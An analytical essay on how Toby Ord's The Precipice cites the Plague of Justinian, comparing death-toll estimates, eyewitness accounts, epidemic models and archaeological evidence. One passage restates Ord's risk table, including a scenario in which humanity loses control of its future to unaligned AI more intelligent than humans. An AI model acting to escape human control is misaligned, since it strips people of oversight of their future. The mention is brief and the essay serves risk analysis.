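# The Plague of Justinian and the Estimate of Natural Risk in Toby Ord's The Precipice

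## The plague of 541 and how The Precipice uses it

The Plague of Justinian was an epidemic of bubonic plague that broke out in the Eastern Roman Empire in 541, during the reign of the emperor Justinian I. It first appeared at Pelusium, a port on the eastern edge of the Nile delta, and reached the capital, Constantinople, in 542. Justinian caught the disease and recovered. The epidemic spread around the Mediterranean, east into the Sasanian Empire of Persia and west into Europe. The first wave was over by 544.

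The cause was the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*, which lives mainly in rodents and passes to people through the bites of their fleas. In bubonic plague the lymph nodes of the groin, armpit or neck swell into painful lumps, and without antibiotics roughly half of patients die. Mortality here means the share of a whole population that died, so it depends as much on how many people caught the disease as on what fraction of them it killed.

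Written records point to at least fifteen further waves of plague between the 540s and about 750, and historians call the entire series the first plague pandemic. The second began with the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Many writers also use "Justinianic Plague" for the whole two centuries, but here "Plague of Justinian" means only the outbreak of 541 to 544. Historians still dispute how many people that outbreak killed. Maximalists think it killed a quarter to a half or more of the Mediterranean population and changed the course of history, while revisionists think its toll and effects have been greatly exaggerated.

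In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that humanity has entered an unusually dangerous period because its power to destroy itself has grown much faster than its wisdom. To compare the dangers, he estimates a probability for each, from asteroids to artificial intelligence. His evidence includes past pandemics, among them the plague of 541.

### Ord's terms

The Precipice is about existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia would also count. An existential risk is a risk of any of these.

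This is a very high bar, as Ord says. Even a terrible new dark age would not count unless the loss of humanity's potential were permanent. A plague could kill a third of a continent, bring down an empire and set back learning for centuries without being an existential catastrophe, provided that people eventually rebuilt. The definition also affects how a catastrophe is dated. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord places it at the point of no return, which may come well before most of the deaths.

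Ord then divides the risks by source. Natural risk is the chance of existential catastrophe from causes that do not depend on human action, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars. Anthropogenic risk is the chance of existential catastrophe from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI. He separates the two because the evidence about them differs. *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for about 200,000 years, which limits how dangerous they can be. Nuclear weapons are less than a century old, so there is no such record for them.

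A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a first estimate of how likely it is in future. An insurer who knows that one house in a thousand burns down each year starts from that number before looking at a particular house's wiring. A reader could easily take Ord's list of historical plagues as a base rate.

### The pandemic passage

Ord begins his discussion of pandemics with four episodes. For each, he gives the share of the world's population that died, not the share in the region where the disease struck.

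| Episode | Share of the world's people killed |
|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | roughly 3%, over three years |
| Black Death, fourteenth century | 5–14% |
| Diseases carried to the Americas after 1492 | as many as 10% |
| Influenza of 1918 | 3–6% |

These numbers vary in reliability. For the Americas, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, nobody knows how many people lived there before contact, and deaths from disease are hard to separate from deaths in war and colonial occupation. The local loss may have been as high as 90%, and the 10% world figure is an upper limit. The range for the Black Death is wide because estimates for Europe alone run from a quarter to half of the population. The 3% figure for the Plague of Justinian comes from a chain of older estimates, not from any count of the dead, so it is less precise than a single number suggests.

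Ord's argument from these episodes begins with the claim that none of them came close to being an existential catastrophe. This is true almost by definition, since humanity is still here and has kept its prospects, but it shows how severe a disaster can be without being existential.

The second step concerns recovery. Ord observes that in "the great bubonic plagues" civilisation in the affected areas faltered and then recovered (quoted in Thorstad 2023, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*). Regional death rates of 25 to 50% did not cause a continent-wide collapse of civilisation, but they changed the relative fortunes of empires and perhaps the course of history. Ord concludes that civilisation would probably survive future events with similar death rates, "even if they were global in scale".

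This step depends on the regional death rate and hardly at all on the share of the world's people killed, so the 3% figure is of little use here. Ord's plural, "plagues", places the Plague of Justinian alongside the Black Death, with a regional death rate of 25 to 50%. A maximalist would accept that range, but a revisionist would say that the Eastern Roman Empire suffered much less. If so, its survival is weaker evidence about what a society can endure, and this step would rest mostly on the Black Death.

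A region's recovery is also weaker evidence that the whole world would recover than that another region would. A country that has lost a third of its people can still draw on trade, migrants and skills from places that the disease spared, but after an equally severe pandemic everywhere there would be no such places. Ord's wording allows for this, since he writes that the record "gives us reason to believe" in recovery, which is a much weaker claim than proof.

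In the third step, Ord turns from historical plagues to the fossil record, which he calls the strongest case against existential risk from natural pandemics. He writes that a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century does not fit with how long humanity and similar species have lasted. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the mathematics behind this kind of claim. Thorstad, a critic of Ord's estimates, accepts the point and adds that he knows of only one confirmed case of a mammal dying out from disease, a species of rat on remote Christmas Island.

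In the fourth step, Ord concedes that the fossil record describes a world of small, scattered populations, and that people no longer live that way. There are now far more people, living more densely and travelling much more, so a new disease has more chances to start and can spread faster. Other changes reduce the risk, including the germ theory of disease, antibiotics, quarantine, public health and the spread of humans to almost every part of the globe. Ord does not claim to know which set of changes has the larger effect. He considers the uncertainty itself bad news, because humanity used to have "a powerful argument that the risk was tiny" and no longer does.

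Ord still thinks the argument has some force. If the natural risk used to be below 1 in 2,000 per century, modern conditions would have to have made pandemics at least twenty times more dangerous for them to pose a 1% risk of extinction today. He finds that unlikely. He therefore expects most of the remaining danger to come indirectly, from a pandemic bad enough to bring down civilisation everywhere, followed by a failure to rebuild it.

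### From the argument to the numbers

Ord collects his estimates in Table 6.1 of the book. Each is his own best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from that source within the next hundred years. The rows that matter here are these:

| Source of risk | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Total natural risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
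| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Total existential risk | 1 in 6 |

Supervolcanoes account for nearly all of the risk in the first row. Ord puts their risk at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million for asteroids and comets and 1 in a billion for stellar explosions. The AI row covers systems that humans fail to align with human values. Ord combines two guesses to estimate this risk: about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.

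The two pandemic rows differ by a factor of more than 300. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord explains the gap by saying that natural pathogens evolve to spread and kill their hosts only to the extent that killing helps them spread, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult can aim directly at mass death. He also expects more people to have the necessary skills as biotechnology becomes cheaper and easier to use.

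Ord calls these numbers subjective, says that readers need not feel compelled to accept them, and notes in the table's caption that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* objects that even this range is surprisingly confident, since one could reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude of such risks. If the figure for natural pandemics were three times too low and the figure for engineered pandemics three times too high, engineered pandemics would still be about 37 times as dangerous. That ranking might not hold under the larger errors the essay describes.

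Ord's total risk estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that people will respond to the dangers as they become obvious. If everyone carried on as before, his estimate would be about 1 in 3. Four years later, after Covid-19, he said in *The Precipice Revisited* that none of his main estimates had moved very far. The pandemic figure he gave there, 1 in 30, is for engineered pandemics. The risk from natural pandemics is too small to make a difference to the total.

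Ord's reasoning for his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics is thin. In the interview he says the changes for better and for worse are hard to weigh against each other, but he thinks they leave the risk somewhere near the level of the other natural risks. Thorstad complains that this is no argument for the number. He points out that many imaginable disasters have probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, and that nobody believes one in 10,000 reruns of Covid-19 would end civilisation for good. A reader replied beneath his post that the thought experiment should instead use 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill half or nearly all of those infected.

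The reader is right about the thought experiment, but it cannot justify the estimate without some account of how often such diseases arise and what they would do to civilisation. Thorstad has the stronger argument here. The survival record sets an upper limit on the risk of extinction, and any number below that limit fits the record equally well, including numbers thousands of times smaller than Ord's. The limit also does not apply directly to a permanent collapse of civilisation, which Ord thinks accounts for most of the danger. His 1 in 10,000 is best read as a judgement that the risk is small but that nobody can now show it to be negligible.

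### Why natural pandemics are not a "natural risk"

Ord's table lists naturally arising pandemics separately from natural risk. He puts "naturally" in quotation marks and discusses these pandemics alongside engineered ones in his chapter on future risks. He told Wiblin and colleagues that human activity may make new outbreaks more likely and that human connections certainly help them spread, so the danger has plausibly been rising over time. He leaves pandemics out of the natural category because the argument from long survival works only for risks that have stayed level or fallen.

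Ord counts as natural only the hazards for which humanity's survival record provides evidence, a boundary he calls a "convenient place to draw that line". Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, thinks the same reasoning should go much further. Risk analysts commonly break a risk down into the hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability, and Baum argues that human civilisation shapes exposure and vulnerability for nearly every natural hazard. Humans do not cause asteroid impacts, but whether a modern society could feed itself after one depends on how that society is organised. On this view, pandemics differ from asteroids in degree, and very few risks would count as purely natural.

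The Plague of Justinian belongs to the discussion of a neighbouring row that happens to have the same value as "total natural risk", and is not part of the evidence for the total itself. Ord uses the plague only as an example of how severe a natural pandemic can be and of how societies recover. He does not calculate an extinction rate from it, and it is hard to see how he could. Four pandemics of this size in the fifteen centuries since 541 would give a base rate of about one every four hundred years for pandemics that kill several per cent of the world's people, but they include no extinction from which to calculate a rate for pandemics that wipe out humanity.

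## Eyewitness figures and calculated death tolls

The estimate that the Plague of Justinian killed roughly 3% of the world's people depends on how many died and how many were alive at the time. No sixth-century record gives either number. The few surviving figures cover only Constantinople and come from people who lived through the outbreak of 542.

The most important of these witnesses, the historian Procopius, wrote that the disease lasted four months and was at its worst for about three. By his account, deaths were at first only a little above normal, but they climbed to 5,000 a day and then to 10,000 "and still more than that". John of Ephesus, a churchman who wrote in Syriac, put the city's dead at 300,000 and said that officials stopped counting at 230,000. He also wrote of 16,000 deaths in a day and the loss of 99.9% of the population.

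These figures are hard to reconcile. In *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, White and Mordechai (2020) assume a city of about 500,000 people, in line with modern estimates. At 10,000 deaths a day, everyone would have died in about seven weeks, so Procopius's peak can have lasted for only part of his three months. John's 300,000 dead would be 60% of the population, far below 99.9%.

It is also unclear how either man could have known. As White and Mordechai point out, the same accounts describe empty streets, unburied corpses and a government that had shut down, so officials could hardly have kept a careful count. Evagrius, another historian of the period, gave a better-founded figure for the deaths from an earthquake at Antioch. He put them at 60,000 and explained that this was how many people had stopped collecting their free bread.

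Modern estimates for Constantinople are mostly lower. Dionysios Stathakopoulos, a historian of Byzantine famine and disease, suggests about 80,000 victims, or 20% of the city, at an average of 880 a day. That average implies an epidemic of about three months, the same length Procopius gives, but it is less than a tenth of the daily deaths he reports at the peak. Stathakopoulos's figure is a best guess because the official records are lost.

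### Totals of up to 100 million

White and Mordechai describe the maximalists' estimate as a quarter to half of the empire's population, or 15 to 100 million deaths over a few years. The fractions and the totals do not match. Stathakopoulos puts the empire's population at about 28 million, so a quarter to half of it would be 7 to 14 million. The empire would have needed 200 million inhabitants for 100 million to be half of its population.

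The largest total, 100 million deaths, is nearly twice the estimated population of Europe, North Africa and the Middle East combined. Fabiano, in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, puts that population at about 54 million in the year 500, out of 253 million worldwide. Even if half of those 54 million people had died, the toll would have been 27 million.

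Such totals make sense only as sums over several generations. Fabiano traced the 100 million to a 2002 article that counted deaths up to the year 590. Another common figure, "at least twenty-five million", comes from a popular history that also describes birth rates staying low for generations, so its author cannot have been describing only the years 541 to 544. When Luke Muehlhauser checked Wikipedia in 2017, its article gave 25 to 50 million deaths over two centuries of recurring plague. Quoting these totals without their dates makes them look like the toll of a single outbreak.

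Estimates of the Black Death's toll grew in the same way. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, an essay that came out of his research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser describes following up the claim that the Black Death killed as many as 200 million people. Most of the academic works he checked had added together the deaths from several plague pandemics, centuries apart. Every chain of citations he could follow ended at a 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas, which gave no source for the number.

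### The sum behind 2.7%

Muehlhauser wanted a figure for the first wave alone, and he could not find a credible one in print. He therefore asked Stathakopoulos how to make a very rough estimate. Stathakopoulos suggested taking the 20% mortality he found plausible for Constantinople and multiplying it by the 28 million people in the empire:

0.20 × 28 million = 5.6 million deaths

Muehlhauser then divided the death toll by an estimate of the world's population at the time. His result, 2.7%, implies a population of about 207 million. Ord's "roughly 3%, over three years" matches this in both size and dates, although the match alone does not show where Ord got his number.

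The calculation has two obvious biases, which push the total in opposite directions. It applies Constantinople's mortality to the whole empire, which probably makes the total too high, because historians generally regard Constantinople as the worst-hit place. Most of the empire's people lived in the countryside, which the figures from the capital don't cover. But the calculation also leaves out everyone who died beyond the empire's borders, for example in Persia and western Europe, which makes the total too low. Nobody knows whether the two errors are similar in size, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

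Changing the inputs shows how much the calculated death toll depends on them. In the last two rows, the plague reaches all 54 million people in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East.

| Assumption | Deaths | Share of 207 million | Share of 253 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the empire | 1.4 million | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% of the empire | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 20% of the empire (Muehlhauser) | 5.6 million | 2.7% | 2.2% |
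| 50% of the empire | 14 million | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| 20% of the whole region | 10.8 million | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| 50% of the whole region | 27 million | 13% | 11% |

Mortality and geographical reach matter far more than the choice of world population, since the larger population figure lowers each result by only about a fifth. If half the empire died, the plague killed about 6% of the world's population, twice Ord's figure, but if 5% died, it killed well below 1%. Ord's 3% therefore depends on a disputed death rate. It assumes that a fifth of the empire died, somewhat below the usual maximalist range.

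The same estimate appears in *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide lists the plague among four of the worst pandemics in recorded history, with around six million deaths, or about 3% of the world's population. It takes its death tolls from Muehlhauser, so it is not independent support for the number. 80,000 Hours prefers his figures because they are more cautious than most, and because academic incentives probably push estimates for historical disasters upwards.

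In a note, however, 80,000 Hours doubts whether the Plague of Justinian belongs on the list at all, citing revisionist work that found little sign of a disaster in papyri, inscriptions and pollen. In another note, it says the estimated toll could instead be too low. If the plague came from Asia, it may have killed many people there whom no estimate includes. Both doubts are reasonable, but the main text gives the figure of six million without mentioning either.

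### Everyone alive or everyone born

Fabiano estimates that the plague killed 0.6–4.4% of the world's population. Most of that range measures something different from Ord's 3%, so it is less helpful as a range around his figure than it looks.

Fabiano calculates the upper figure from an estimate that 26.59 billion people were born between the years 1 and 1200. The first plague pandemic lasted for about 17% of that time, so he assigns it 17% of the births, or about 4.5 billion. About 21% of the world's people lived in the affected regions, so slightly under a billion people could have been exposed to plague. If it killed 20% of them, the death toll was about 200 million, or 4.4% of the 4.5 billion.

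For the lower figure, he divides Wikipedia's toll of 30 to 50 million by the same 4.5 billion, which gives roughly 0.6–1%. The result is small because the denominator is so large. Even 30 million deaths is more than five times Muehlhauser's total, and 30 to 50 million would be 12–20% of the 253 million people alive in the year 500.

That percentage would be misleading too, since it compares two centuries of deaths with the population at one moment. Dividing the deaths by the number of births during the pandemic gives the chance that someone born in that period would eventually die of plague. Dividing one outbreak's deaths by the population alive at the time gives the share of humanity that the outbreak killed. The second calculation is the relevant one for Ord's discussion of whether civilisation can survive a sudden loss, because losing a fifth of the population in three years is a very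 different shock from losing the same number of people over two hundred.

Fabiano's upper figure is about the same under either reading. The number of births appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out, leaving 20% mortality among 21% of the world's people, or about 4.2%. A single outbreak that killed a fifth of everyone in the region would give roughly the same result. Fabiano considers this a worst case and "almost certainly too high", because it assumes plague struck everywhere with equal force. A maximalist would disagree, since 20% is below the maximalist range even for the empire.

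The lower figure, 0.6%, cannot be read in that second way. Fabiano nevertheless compares the whole range with 10% for the Black Death, which is a share of the people alive at the time, and in one table he dates the range to 541–542. He is very likely right that the Black Death was deadlier, but 0.6% should not be used as a low estimate for the Plague of Justinian.

### Could plague have killed half of Constantinople?

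Epidemic models are another way to check the eyewitness accounts, because the way a disease spreads limits how fast and for how long it can kill. White and the revisionist historian Mordechai built seven models of the outbreak in Constantinople. Each uses a set of equations to calculate how many healthy people become infected, and how many of those then recover or die. Some also include an incubation period.

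Two of the models cover pneumonic plague, a lung infection that passes directly between people through the air and kills nearly all untreated patients. Four cover bubonic plague, which fleas spread among rats. As the rats die, the fleas become more likely to bite people. The seventh combines both forms. White and Mordechai took the biological values mainly from modern outbreaks and laboratory studies, and assumed a population of 500,000 people with one rat per person.

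They then compared the results with the written sources, taken at face value. For total deaths, they used 250,000, half the city's population. They turned Procopius's "four months" into 120 days with more than 100 plague deaths each, and his three worst months into 90 days with more than 250 deaths each.

| | Historical target | Five models with bubonic plague | Two pneumonic models |
|---|---|---|---|
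| Total deaths | 250,000 | about 315,000–340,000 | about 1 |
| Highest daily deaths | 10,000 | about 12,800–15,200 | below 1 |
| Days above 100 deaths | 120 | 70–76, plus 27 later days in one model | 0 |
| Days above 250 deaths | 90 | 60–64 | 0 |

With the values chosen, pneumonic plague fails to spread because each patient infects only about 0.2 other people before dying. Bubonic plague kills 63–68% of the city, which is more than maximalists suppose, and does so faster than Procopius described.

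White and Mordechai also varied all the uncertain values at once. The middle half of each model's results then included 250,000 deaths, but only one bubonic model matched the 120 days, and none matched the 90 days. In the pneumonic models, the disease usually either died out at once or killed almost everybody.

White and Mordechai conclude that their work "casts doubt" on maximalist interpretations without disproving them. Even this is generous to the revisionist side. Bubonic plague could have killed half of Constantinople according to the models, three of which gave between 250,000 and 257,000 deaths, almost exactly the target, when White and Mordechai assumed one rat for every two people. The mismatch is mainly in timing and depends on daily thresholds that they call arbitrary. The models also leave out flight from the city, changes of season and differences between neighbourhoods, any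 of which might have made a real epidemic slower and longer.

A more serious problem for the maximalists is that these bubonic models describe what happened in Constantinople only if the city had hundreds of thousands of rats. Archaeologists have recovered only a few dozen rat bones from the eastern Mediterranean, spread over centuries, though such bones are hard to find. No surviving account clearly mentions rats dying in large numbers.

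Modest changes in the number of rats, the behaviour of fleas or the rate of infection produced very different epidemics. Conditions must have varied at least as much between Mediterranean towns, so a single mortality rate for the whole empire, whether 20% or 50%, is hard to defend in Muehlhauser's calculation.

### A model with volcanoes and hunger

A newer model seems to support the maximalists. In *A Theory of the Linkage between Volcanoes, Climate Cooling, Malnutrition and Epidemics*, a preprint posted in September 2026, Phillips, de Jong and colleagues ask whether two large volcanic eruptions, in 536 and 540, made the plague worse. Dust and sulphate from the eruptions dimmed the sun. In the model, the world cools by up to 1.5°C, harvests fail, and most people's food stores fall to about a tenth of normal. Hunger then weakens immune systems, so plague spreads more easily and kills faster.

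Phillips and colleagues ran the model for three groups: a vulnerable fifth of the population, an affluent fifth, and the majority in between. Plague passes from animals to people in 541 and every five years after that. People flee once about 0.5% of the population is infected, and return when the danger has passed. Plague kills 17% of the population in the first year. After three decades, the total is 36% according to the weighted result in the body of the paper, although the abstract gives about 39%. Another 19% die of other illnesses linked to hunger over the same three decades.

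Phillips and colleagues say their result is consistent with historical estimates. That agreement is weak evidence, because the model already uses some of those estimates and a good deal of data from the Black Death. They took the transmission rates for lice and human fleas from a study that fitted them to death records from Black Death towns and later plague outbreaks. They checked the strength of the link between hunger and infection by comparing only two towns, Givry in 1348 and Florence in 1400. They estimated the share of people ill at the peak by assuming that the first wave had killed 20–30% of the population, then chose a lower share as the threshold at which people flee.

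None of this fixes the answer at 36%, and the model could have produced a milder epidemic. But someone who doubts that the plague of 541 resembled the Black Death would not have chosen these inputs, and has little reason to accept the output. Phillips and colleagues say their main conclusion is about how an eruption could have worsened an epidemic, and is "not a quantitative reconstruction".

The results can depend heavily on the inputs chosen for pneumonic plague. It causes almost three-quarters of plague deaths among the majority group in the preprint, but cannot spread at all in White and Mordechai's standard runs. White and Mordechai's values imply 0.2 new infections per patient, while the preprint's appendix gives 1.12 in its text and 0.7 in its table of values. Either of the preprint's figures is high enough to sustain an epidemic when insects are also spreading the disease.

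Reviewers disagreed about the preprint *A Theory of the Linkage between Volcanoes, Climate Cooling, Malnutrition and Epidemics*. On its public discussion page, one anonymous referee in October 2026 called it "deeply impressive" and its modelling careful. Another thought it was not ready for publication, objecting that the sources show no famine on the scale the model predicts, that historians would also find its plague mortality hard to accept, and that its share of pneumonic deaths does not match well-documented outbreaks.

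The second referee also questioned Phillips and colleagues' test of the model against English harvests after an eruption in 1345. The worst of those harvests came in 1349 and 1350, after plague had killed many farm workers. The plague may therefore have caused some of the damage attributed to the volcano in the model.

The preprint's result depends heavily on conditions that nobody measured. In its experiments, plague mortality falls from 36% to 6% without the hunger caused by the eruptions, and rises from 36% to 56% if nobody flees.

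## Papyri, coins, pollen, graves and ancient DNA

Eyewitness accounts and epidemic models cannot establish how many people the Plague of Justinian killed, so historians look for indirect evidence. If a quarter or half of the population died within three years, far fewer people would have been left to pay taxes, plough fields and put up buildings, and this should be visible in surviving documents and physical remains.

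Maximalists think the plague had severe and lasting effects. Kyle Harper, a historian of Rome, has called it one of the two "most severe biological catastrophes in history" and argued that it killed 50–60% of the population. The German historian Mischa Meier treats it as a break between late antiquity and the Byzantine Middle Ages. Peter Sarris, a Cambridge historian, argued in *The Justinianic plague* (2002) that the coinage is evidence of a crisis in imperial finances, most likely caused by large-scale depopulation. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* summarises the effects that Meier and Sarris propose: fewer workers grew less food, trade collapsed, falling tax revenue left the army short of money, and in the longer run scarce labour raised the survivors' wages.

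Mordechai and Eisenberg make the revisionist case in *Rejecting Catastrophe* (2019). They accept that plague spread widely and killed many people in some places, but deny that it killed a substantial share of whole societies. In their view, historians have filled gaps in the sixth-century evidence with the death rate of the Black Death. They write in *The Justinianic Plague and global pandemics* that the idea of a catastrophe survives because it evokes "a terrifying myth of what plague should do".

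In December 2019 the two historians and four colleagues published a wider survey in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Mordechai (2020) explains in *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?* that they chose datasets that were mostly independent of one another, preferably dated to the exact year, and compared the trends before and after 541. Mordechai argued in *Justinianic Plague Not a Landmark Pandemic?* (Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, 2019) that if plague had killed a third to a half of the Mediterranean population, there should be evidence of it, and the researchers found none in their survey.

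### Texts and laws

The PNAS team first used a near-complete catalogue of texts about eighteen waves of plague. They counted the words about the disease in each text and rated how fully it described the symptoms. Most texts were very short and mentioned few symptoms or none. *Rejecting Catastrophe* adds that one historian who covered the years 582–602 left out two outbreaks in Constantinople. Procopius's remark that plague killed half of the survivors comes from a tirade in which he calls Justinian a demon and blames him for a trillion deaths.

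Sarris replied to the revisionists in *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021). In the University of Cambridge's summary of the article, he calls the word counts crude because authors wrote different kinds of books. Procopius interrupted a long military history to describe the plague, and Sarris finds that more telling than the length of the description. The objection is fair, since a chronicler who gives a disaster only one line may write that briefly about every event.

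Mordechai and Eisenberg's search of a biographical dictionary covering 527–641 is harder to dismiss. Among several thousand people, they found eight who might have died of plague and only two who probably did. None of the eight died in the first outbreak. However, the dictionary mostly covers prominent people, who could leave an infected city more easily than the poor.

Laws are a more direct record of what the government was doing. Harper had pointed out that 142 of Justinian's laws survive from 533–542 but only 31 from 543–565, and he connected the fall with plague. Mordechai and Eisenberg counted the laws year by year:

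| Year | New laws |
|---|---|
| 535–539 | 13–32 each year |
| 540 | 1 or 2 |
| 541 | 9 |
| 542 | 4 or 6 |
| 543 | 2 |
| 544 | 6 or 7 |

The steep fall in legislation came in 540, before the plague. Mordechai and Eisenberg attribute it to changes already under way in the Eastern Roman state. Justinian had completed his codification of Roman law in 534, and the burst of new laws that followed may have ended on its own.

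Sarris answers that law-making fell sharply again from 546 until Justinian's death in 565. Harper's total of 31 laws in 23 years supports him, since that is about 1.3 a year, well below the rate of 541–544. But a decline that began four years after plague reached the capital could have many causes.

The contents of the laws support Sarris's argument better than their number does. In a law of March 542 to support the empire's bankers, Justinian wrote of an "encircling presence of death" that had "spread to every region". In 544 he tried to control prices and wages, complaining that workers had turned to greed after God's "chastening". Sarris reads these and other laws of 542–545 as emergency measures against depopulation.

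Mordechai and Eisenberg reply that the wage law concerns only the capital, and that none of the four laws issued from April 542, while people were dying in the city, deals with plague. They call the wage law the only one that alludes to the disease, yet mention in a footnote that the banking law refers to death everywhere. They date the banking law to 1 March, before plague reached Constantinople, but Justinian could have been reacting to news from Egypt and Palestine. The two laws are good evidence of disruption and a shortage of workers in the capital, but they don't show whether a tenth or a half of the workers had died.

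### Coins and trade

The empire's main gold coin was the solidus, and its largest common copper coin was the follis. Maximalists have argued that copper became more valuable against gold after 542 because labour had become scarce and expensive. Mordechai and Eisenberg put that change in a longer series:

| Period | Folles per solidus |
|---|---|
| 512–538 | 360 |
| 538–542 | 210 |
| 542–550 | 180 |
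| 550–565 | 216 |
| 565 | 525 |
| 570 | 720 |

The change from 210 to 180 was much smaller than the change in 538 and soon reversed. Whatever moved the exchange rate in 538 could have moved it again in 542.

Sarris relies more on the coins' weight. The government issued some lighter solidi, the first reduction in the gold currency since the fourth century, and made the copper coins of Constantinople lighter around the time of the banking law. A state that had lost many taxpayers could collect taxes in full-weight gold and pay its bills in the lighter coins.

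But the lighter solidi may date from as early as 538 or 539, according to Mordechai and Eisenberg. The mints marked them clearly and kept making full-weight solidi, and many of the lighter coins turn up near the frontiers, so the government may have used them for payments abroad. The follis lost only about 10% of its weight, which had been unusually heavy. Justinian was also paying for wars and large building projects, which could have strained his finances without any plague. Sarris now says that plague "exacerbated" existing financial problems. This explanation fits the dates better than one in which depopulation was the main cause, but it makes the coins much weaker evidence of mass death.

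The PNAS team instead counted coins from archaeological excavations as an indicator of economic activity, and found that coins continued to circulate in similar quantities after 541. But Henry Gruber examined more than 1,400 deposits of late antique ceramics in Spain and Portugal and found that pottery imports fell by about 90% from their earlier peak, starting in the middle of the sixth century. Justinian was conquering part of Spain at the time, which should have brought more trade from the east. Gruber suggests that coins reflected imperial business, such as soldiers' pay, while pottery reflected commerce.

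His result undermines the claim that nothing material changed when plague arrived. It does not measure deaths, because imports could have fallen through a loss of potters, ships or customers. The date, "the middle of the sixth century", is also too broad to place the fall in 542.

### Papyri, inscriptions and pollen

Egypt, where the first recorded outbreak occurred, is also where most papyri survive. The PNAS survey counted both administrative and private documents, because mass death should have left fewer people to write them. It found no break in the numbers after 541. The count is only a rough guide to population, since which papyri survive depends heavily on which archives stayed dry. In 2002, Sarris instead used papyri to study how landowners responded to the crisis. A steady number of documents is compatible with his argument, because landlords short of tenants would still have written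 leases and letters.

The survey's inscriptions came from the whole Mediterranean. Many record building dedications, so a ruined economy should have produced fewer of them, but their number did not fall either. *Rejecting Catastrophe* adds that only two of the thousands of inscriptions from two centuries name plague as a cause of death.

Sarris attributed the shortage of plague epitaphs to a breakdown in burial customs. The historian Nancy Benovitz found that dated epitaphs in Palestine and Arabia became more common at the time of the first outbreak, and took this as a sign of plague. Mordechai and Eisenberg object that maximalists cannot count both a lack of epitaphs and an abundance of them as support. Their objection holds against the general argument, but it does not explain why dated epitaphs became more common in that region at that time.

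They also found circular reasoning in the dating of a Sicilian gravestone. The stone records the deaths of three boys in the sixth year of a fifteen-year tax cycle, which could be any of six years in the sixth century, and it doesn't name a cause. Scholars took the stone as evidence that plague reached Sicily in the first outbreak, then used the outbreak to date the stone.

Pollen provides evidence about the countryside, where few people wrote anything down. It settles on lakes and sinks into the mud in layers. If farmers died and nobody took over their land, cereal pollen should decline, but the PNAS team found no such change. Surveys of ancient settlements in Palestine also point to growth between the mid-sixth and mid-seventh centuries, although the historian Hugh Kennedy has argued that towns in neighbouring Syria declined. The pollen result is strong evidence against farmland lying empty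 for generations, but much weaker evidence about the 540s themselves, because scientists can rarely date such mud to within a few years.

### A short shock followed by recovery

The revisionists' data therefore test some versions of the maximalist case better than others. If half the people of the Mediterranean died and later waves kept the population down, building, farming and record-keeping should all have suffered for decades. It is hard to see how such a loss could leave no trace in so many independent datasets.

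A loss of a fifth of the population, recovered within a generation, would be far harder to detect. Precise dates do not help much when the number of records fluctuates widely. Justinian issued nine laws in one year and two in another, and nobody could find a 20% fall in population in such a series. The number of inscriptions and official documents also does not closely follow population, since the rich paid for most monuments and a depleted government may write more letters.

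Mordechai and Eisenberg themselves cite a possible example in a footnote. A study of Constantinople's grain supply suggests that the city lost perhaps a third of its people in 542 and returned to its former size within a few years. They also allow that Syria and Palestine might have lost many people and recovered too quickly for archaeologists to notice. But a city can regain its population through migration from the countryside, so Constantinople's recovery would not mean that the empire had recovered.

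In his 2020 article, Mordechai concludes that any demographic effects were "inconsequential". The datasets support the narrower conclusion that no large and lasting fall in population began in 541. They are compatible both with mortality of a few per cent and with the 20% used in the estimate of 5.6 million deaths.

Mordechai and Eisenberg (2020), in *Plague, paleogenetics, and the boundaries of the discipline of history*, also draw on political history, arguing that Justinian's legal reforms held and that his building programme and military campaigns continued. Sarris responds that a state's resilience does not make the challenge it faced less real. Governments have kept fighting wars despite terrible losses, so political continuity is poor evidence of how many ordinary people died.

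### Graves and plague DNA

Graves give direct evidence of deaths, and epidemics tend to make shared graves more common. The PNAS team found that shared graves did become more common, but the increase began well before 541, so plague cannot have started it.

Plague kills too quickly to mark the skeleton, so geneticists look for fragments of *Yersinia pestis* DNA in the teeth. They drill into a tooth and test the remains of the pulp, which had a rich blood supply in life. A positive result shows that the person was infected at death, but a negative result is less informative because the DNA may have decayed.

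Researchers made several of the first finds in Bavaria. At Aschheim, near Munich, about 34 of 438 graves held more than one body. If everyone in those shared graves died of plague, the disease could have killed at least 35–53% of the community, but geneticists had tested only a few of the skeletons. In one study they tested 19, and eight were positive by a broad standard. At nearby Altenerding, a cemetery of at least 1,521 graves, a team tested 20 people from double graves and found plague DNA in two, but only one result was robust. Mourners there buried the dead with costly clothes and jewellery, which doesn't suggest a community overwhelmed by corpses.

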